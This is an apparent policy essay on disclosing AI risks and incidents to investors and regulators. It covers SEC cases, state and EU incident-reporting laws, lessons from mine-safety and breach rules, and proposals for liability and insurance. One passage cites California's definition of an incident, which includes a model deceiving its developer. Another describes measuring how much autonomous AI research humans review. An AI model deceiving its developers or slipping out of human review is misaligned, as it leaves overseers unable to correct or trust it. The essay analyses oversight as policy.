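The ban on misleading investors also covers AI washing, and the SEC has brought cases over it. In 2024 it charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false or misleading claims about how they used AI. They agreed to pay $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

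Presto Automation, a formerly listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants and claimed that it removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025, the SEC found that most orders had needed human help. It ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine.

Penalties of this size may not deter a large company. If an exaggerated claim raised the value of a $1 billion company by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1 million. Investor lawsuits can cost far more. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of seven class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* nevertheless describes litigation over AI disclosures as limited.

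Both SEC cases concerned claims about what AI could do. An exaggerated claim about safety can break the same law, but it is harder to prove false. Investigators could count how many restaurant orders needed human help, but no similar count can test a company's statement that it takes safety seriously. Courts also often find that no reasonable investor would rely on vague optimism.

### Reports that go to safety regulators

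Newer AI laws require developers to report dangerous incidents even if they cost shareholders nothing. Most of these reports go to officials, not investors.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber rule (Form 8-K) | Material cyber incidents | Four business days after judging the incident material | Everyone |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
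| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials |

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had duties under EU law since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were also due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027.

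California's narrow definition of an incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Gemini break-ins would probably fall outside it because, according to Google, they caused no injuries or damage. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies. Investors could learn from it that incidents were becoming more common, but not which companies' shares should be valued lower as a result.

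Investors can see more of what developers do to prevent accidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and to summarise the results in a report on each new frontier model. It also bans materially false statements about such risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the direct effect of a fine on a large developer's share price would be negligible.

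The duty to publish could still make investors more suspicious of a company that discloses little. In Dye's model, a manager with bad test results can stay quiet because investors think the company may not have tested. If the law requires a company to assess its AI models, investors know it has results and can ask why its report includes so little about them.

Confidential incident reports could also affect what companies tell investors. A developer that has reported a serious incident to officials would take a legal risk if it kept telling shareholders that such incidents were merely possible. Its duty to disclose the incident itself would still depend on whether the incident was material.

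### The SEC's current policy

The SEC has not written disclosure rules specifically for AI (The Pomerantz Monitor, *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting*, 2026). In June 2024 its staff said existing rules could already require companies to disclose material information about AI. They said they would check whether companies disclosed risks specific to their business and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Neither the staff's statement nor the committee's recommendation is binding, and SEC chair Paul Atkins has preferred to rely on materiality.

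The SEC may be paying more attention to AI disclosures. SEC enforcement chief David Woodcock said in an interview Reuters published on October 30, 2026, that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said. He named no companies. Reuters reported his comments alongside investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals, in which AI companies invest in their own customers or suppliers. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) also links the scrutiny to how companies finance AI. So the SEC may be more concerned about hidden financial risks than about unsafe models.

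Shareholders may lose one way to ask for more information. In September 2026 the SEC moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). Under those rules, someone who has owned as little as $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can put a proposal to a shareholder vote. In 2024, a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote.

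Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so managers can ignore them. But the proposals give index funds and other diversified owners a way to ask for safeguards that don't raise the share price. Without them, these owners would have to rely more on private talks with managers and on votes against directors.

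## What mandatory disclosure has achieved, and proposals for AI

Disclosure rules are supposed to give investors information they will react to, so that managers try to avoid a bad reaction. US lawmakers have required disclosure of mine accidents, data breaches and cyberattacks. The mining rule is the cleanest test of this approach because the information was already public.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

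In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, with a section on mine safety. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the resulting SEC rules require listed mining companies to report safety violations mine by mine, along with pending legal cases and total penalties, including penalties they are contesting. If a mine receives an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious safety breach, its owner must file a Form 8-K.

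The federal mine safety regulator already published these records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could isolate the effect of also putting them in financial reports, where investors usually look. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%.

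In a hypothetical mine with 500 workers, where four in every 100 are injured each year, a 13% fall would prevent 2.6 injuries a year. The lost productivity would equal the output of 4.5 workers, or $450,000 a year if each costs $100,000, so the owner would pay about $173,000 for each injury prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that an injury costs a company roughly $100,000, so on these numbers the owner wouldn't have made the improvement without extra pressure.

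Investors seem to have supplied it. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Chicago Booth also reports that the median share price reaction to a safety citation was 1.4 percentage points more negative when the company filed a Form 8-K. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $70 million. If investors had been reading the website, the form would have given them little reason to react more strongly, so investors had probably been underpricing the danger. Some may also have overreacted to an alarming announcement.

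Stricter inspections after the explosion could explain part of the improvement if they focused on listed owners. But more inspections would normally produce more citations, and citations fell.

In *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, Burton (2016) takes a much less favourable view of the mining rule and similar requirements in the same law. The lost productivity gives this view some support. Shareholders bear that loss while miners get most of the benefit, so a disclosure rule can make workplaces safer without making shareholders richer.

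The mining rule is also stricter than most proposals for AI. Government inspectors write the record, so a company can't decide for itself that nothing happened. The company must report every imminent danger order, even one too minor to matter to shareholders. AI companies have no comparable inspectors, and a rule that lets each company judge whether its own incident is material may achieve much less.

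### Breach-notification laws

US states passed breach-notification laws to protect consumers, not investors. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare companies that already faced such a law with companies that didn't.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state data breach disclosure laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. Musaib Ashraf and Jayanthi Sunder (2023) found that shareholders' risk fell after states passed these laws, which is consistent with managers protecting data better. But a study of 3,615 firms from 1997 to 2019 found that the laws increased the risk of share-price crashes.

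Both findings about shareholders could be right. Suppose that without a disclosure law, 4% of companies suffer a breach each year that costs 5% of their value, and the news leaks out gradually, so the share price falls half a percentage point a week for ten weeks. With a law, managers take more care and only 3% of companies suffer a breach, but the price falls 5% on the day of the announcement. The average company's expected annual loss drops from 0.20% to 0.15% of its value, while the proportion of companies with a sudden 5% fall rises from zero to 3%.

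How researchers define a crash can add to the difference. They often count a week as a crash if the share's return is more than about 3.2 standard deviations below its average. If better security reduced the standard deviation of a company's weekly returns from 4% to 3%, the fall needed to qualify would shrink from 12.8% to 9.6%, and a 10% fall would newly count as a crash.

It is also hard to tell which companies a law affected. Each law protects its state's residents wherever the company is based, so a Texas retailer with customers in California had to notify them even before Texas had its own law. A study that classifies companies by headquarters would wrongly treat that retailer as unaffected.

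Investors who own many shares should care more about the smaller average loss than about the sudden falls. If an AI incident rule led to more one-day crashes, that alone wouldn't show that the rule had failed.

### Form 8-K reports of cyber incidents

The SEC's 2023 cyber rule is the usual model for AI disclosure proposals, but its effects are harder to measure. Smaller companies had until June 2024 to start reporting incidents, six months longer than others, so a researcher could compare the two groups over those six months. However, Ostertág and Stanek collected only 48 reports from the rule's first 18 months, and at that rate the comparison would include only about 16 reports.

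Strauss and colleagues say the rule "seems to have worked", because companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable way and appear to devote more resources to security. This is a judgment, not an estimate of the rule's effect, and companies might have spent more on security anyway as attacks became more common.

Quick reports also contain less detail, because a company that has just found an intruder rarely knows what the break-in will cost. In a 2024 review, the law firm Paul Hastings found that companies filed 78% of reports within eight days of discovering the incident, but fewer than 10% of reports described its material impact.

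Some early reports described incidents that companies hadn't judged material. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that hackers working for a foreign state had read senior executives' emails, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, used for voluntary disclosures, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

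The share price losses in Ostertág and Stanek's sample were several times those in most earlier breach studies. A rule that requires companies to report only material incidents will produce a sample of costly ones, so the larger losses don't show that investors have become stricter.

### Which problem each proposal would address

The main proposals for AI disclosure differ in whether they could correct underpricing, reduce external costs, or do both.

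The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wants companies to report on AI more consistently. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would say what they mean by AI, how their boards oversee it, and how they use it in material ways, both internally and in consumer products. This could help investors compare two banks' chatbots, but it is aimed only at underpricing. Velazquez points out in *What SEC AI Disclosure Rules Have to Do with Union Bargaining* that the SEC exists to protect investors, not workers. Velazquez is vice chair of the committee's disclosure subcommittee but wrote in a personal capacity.

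Strauss and colleagues propose a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents. Companies would have to report a change to an AI model, or a failure, only if it meaningfully affected their operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service and the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends.

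They also want an annual section on how the company tests its AI, who is accountable for it, and which suppliers it relies on. For the largest companies, this section may matter more than the incident reports, because an incident has to be enormous to be material to a company of that size. Of the AI-related Form 8-K filings they collected over nearly three years, only 56, or 0.7%, came from Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet.

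Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement would cover costs to people outside the company. It would state who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish one because the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests with wider ones.

Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. A fuller report could expose any harm the company causes others to public criticism, but the people harmed couldn't sue under Delaware's public benefit law, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the company's duty to balance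 shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects.

The fourth proposal concerns AI that helps to build new AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would give the US government more information about this work. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, sets out a detailed scheme for developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

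Each quarter, these developers would report how much computing power they devote to research that AI does autonomously, and what share of the results humans review. If a developer's AI produces 10,000 pieces of work a week and staff check 1,000, the review rate is 10%. If output doubles and staff still check 1,000, the rate drops to 5%. Officials could use these reports to see human oversight weakening even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

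Most of this information would be confidential, and only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight would be public. ARI's scheme would therefore do little to correct underpricing. It could still reduce external costs because the government would use the reports when setting minimum safety standards, which developers would have to meet even if shareholders gained nothing.

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
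|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC advisory committee | Material use of AI | Definition of AI, board oversight, main uses | Investors | Regular filings | Existing securities law |
| Strauss and colleagues | AI incident with a meaningful effect on the business | The incident and its effects, plus an annual account of AI risks and controls | Investors | Four business days for incidents | SEC enforcement |
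| Chakravorti | Anthropic's public benefit status | Costs to other people, and whether oversight works | The public | Delaware's existing report is due at least every two years | Voluntary |
| ARI | Large training runs and spending, or a material change in research automation | Computing power used by autonomous AI, and human review | Federal government, with limited public summaries | Quarterly, or four business days after discovering a material change | Penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records |

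PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes another bill, which would require developers of advanced AI to report safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government. The draft Great American AI Act would add a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must publish about their training data and algorithms. That information might help outsiders anticipate some failures, but investors wouldn't learn from it which failures had occurred.

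### Vague reports and hidden incidents

The most predictable problem is boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to start with guidance modelled on its 2011 memo about cyber risk, which set out what companies should discuss in each part of their annual report. But *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that companies' cyber warnings became less useful for predicting incidents after that guidance. If the SEC similarly told every company to discuss AI failures, nearly all would, including those at little risk of them.

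Numbers are harder to turn into boilerplate than prose. A company could report how many AI incidents it had, how many people each affected and how long each took to stop. Strauss and colleagues propose machine-readable tags so that analysts can compare these facts across companies. Companies with good detection systems would at first look worse than those that never check, so companies should also explain in their annual reports how they look for failures.

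A rule must also define an incident clearly. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government. Four years later, the law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If the definition is vague, a cautious company may report trivial errors while a less scrupulous one reports nothing.

Even under a clear disclosure rule, companies have a reason to hide bad news. Suppose reporting an AI failure would lower a company's value by $60 million. If the company hides the failure and outsiders discover it, the company loses that $60 million, another $20 million because investors trust it less, and the amount of any fine. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine must exceed $160 million for hiding the failure to cost more on average than reporting it, but if the chance is 75%, even a small fine is enough.

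Actual fines have been far below $160 million. In 2024 the SEC accused four companies of misleading investors about the effects of the SolarWinds attack. The largest penalty was $4 million, for Unisys, which had described cyber risks as hypothetical even though it knew of two break-ins. Fines of that size deter concealment only if companies are fairly sure that someone will find out.

Whistleblower protections and inspections would raise the chance of discovery. ARI includes both, with government examiners testing models and checking each developer's safety practices. This would make AI more like mining, where a company can't easily hide what an inspector has already recorded.

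### Attackers, lawsuits and unlisted companies

A detailed incident report can help criminals. If a flaw affects a model that 1,000 companies use, publishing the technical details before the developer has fixed it would put all of them at risk. The SEC's cyber rule already lets companies leave out details that would impede their response. The US attorney general can also allow a delay for national security or public safety, as happened in 2024 after thieves stole records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

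Criminals have tried to exploit the reporting duty. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had attacked, had failed to report the incident. The reporting requirement hadn't yet taken effect, but the episode shows that attackers may use a deadline to pressure victims. An AI rule could reduce this danger by requiring companies to send technical details to officials and affected customers first, while telling the public who suffered harm and how much.

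Companies also fear that a frank report will become evidence in a lawsuit. The cyber rule gives them limited protection from private fraud claims if they fail to file a report on time, but not if they file a misleading one. ARI would protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. Developers would remain liable for the harm they cause, because a report that shielded them from such claims would encourage honesty but weaken the incentive to prevent accidents.

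SEC rules also don't cover many private companies. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law. Before it, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The law raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who fall below the SEC's income and wealth tests. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people put money into it, so ten vehicles with 300 investors each count as ten shareholders instead of 3,000.

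Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each investment vehicle and capping how much a company can raise privately before it must register, for example at $1 billion. Their main examples were OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reform would also cover future large private developers. It wouldn't cover a hospital chain with a single wealthy owner, even if the chain used AI to diagnose thousands of patients.

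Safety laws can cover such companies directly. ARI's scheme depends on computing power and spending, so a developer couldn't escape it by staying private. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on advanced AI that covers incident reporting. But such laws focus on developers, and most companies that use AI don't develop it.

The SEC is trying to require less disclosure. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), it proposed in May 2026 to let companies report every six months instead of every three, and to reduce the number of companies that must follow its full disclosure rules. It also proposed repealing its climate disclosure rules, which were two years old. Supporters of AI disclosure will therefore have difficulty getting a new rule from the SEC soon. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports disappear, companies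 should in return have to disclose more when something important happens.

### What a useful incident report might contain

A workable rule could combine the mining rule's fixed triggers with the cyber rule's short deadline. For example, a company might have to report any AI failure that injures someone, costs other people at least $1 million or gives an outsider access to private data. The company would have four business days from when it discovers the failure, not from when it decides the failure is material.

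The table shows what an invented bank worth $10 billion might publish under such a rule.

| Item | The bank's report |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service chatbot, with the name and version of the outside developer's model |
| Failure | Told customers they could withdraw retirement savings without a tax penalty |
| Duration | February 1 to March 1, 2027 |
| Discovery and filing | Discovered Monday, March 1; filed Friday, March 5 |
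| People affected | About 12,400 customers |
| Loss to customers | About $18.6 million, or $1,500 each |
| Expected cost to the bank | $14 million in compensation and $3 million in repairs and legal work |
| Loss customers will still bear | $4.6 million |
| Likely cause | A software update removed a check against current tax rules; the bank is still investigating whether the model contributed |
| Testing before the update | 200 sample questions, none about early withdrawals |
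| Response | Staff now answer all questions about withdrawals |
| Next update | Within 30 days |

The bank expects to lose $17 million, or 0.17% of its value, and might reasonably decide that this isn't material. If companies have to disclose only material failures, investors might never hear about this one. A report would still be useful to them, because a bank that tested an update on 200 questions and missed a common one may have other problems.

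Disclosing the model's name would also help. If ten banks using the same model reported similar failures within the same month, investors and customers would have reason to suspect the model, even if each bank's loss was small.

The report separates the bank's cost from the $4.6 million that customers will still bear. Investors have no reason to subtract that amount from the share price, but customers, courts and regulators can use the figure to decide whether the bank should pay more. An estimate made after four days will often be wrong, so the rule should let companies give ranges and correct them without penalty.

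### Liability and insurance for costs to other people

Even if incident reports were perfect, firms would still reject some worthwhile safeguards. In the earlier example, a $4 million safeguard prevents $15 million of expected damage, but the firm rejects it because it would bear only $200 million of the $1,000 million that an incident costs. Courts could change its decision by making it also pay as little as a twelfth of the $800 million that other people would lose.

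More expensive safeguards require stronger liability. If the safeguard cost $10 million, it would still be worth buying for society, but the firm would buy it only if courts made it pay for at least 58% of the damage to others. This is difficult when victims can't tell which company's AI harmed them, or when each loses too little to sue. Public incident reports could help victims, which is another reason companies may resist writing such reports.

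Shavell showed that liability works poorly against firms that can't pay. Mandatory insurance would add little to the incentives of a $4 trillion developer, but it could add more to those of a start-up with $150 million.

If the start-up must insure against the full $1,000 million and the yearly chance of an incident is 2%, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, before its own expenses and profit. If the safeguard reduces the chance to 0.5%, the expected payment falls to $5 million. An insurer that can verify the safeguard could therefore lower the premium by up to $15 million, far more than the safeguard's $4 million cost. If the insurer can't verify it, the insurance would give the start-up no reason to buy the safeguard.

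Insurers have little data for estimating these risks, and mandatory incident reports would help. But the reports wouldn't stop one model from failing at thousands of companies on the same day. If insurers still refused to offer cover, a legal duty to buy it would in effect ban companies that couldn't operate without it.

The US nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. AI developers could share large losses in a similar way, which would also give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law limits the nuclear industry's liability, so a large enough accident would still leave victims or taxpayers with part of the cost.

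Governments have to rely on prevention for accidents that would cost more than companies and insurers can pay. ARI proposes that senior officials be able to order an immediate halt to the development or use of a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. Such evidence may exist only inside the developer, so this power would depend on honest reports, inspections and employees willing to speak up.
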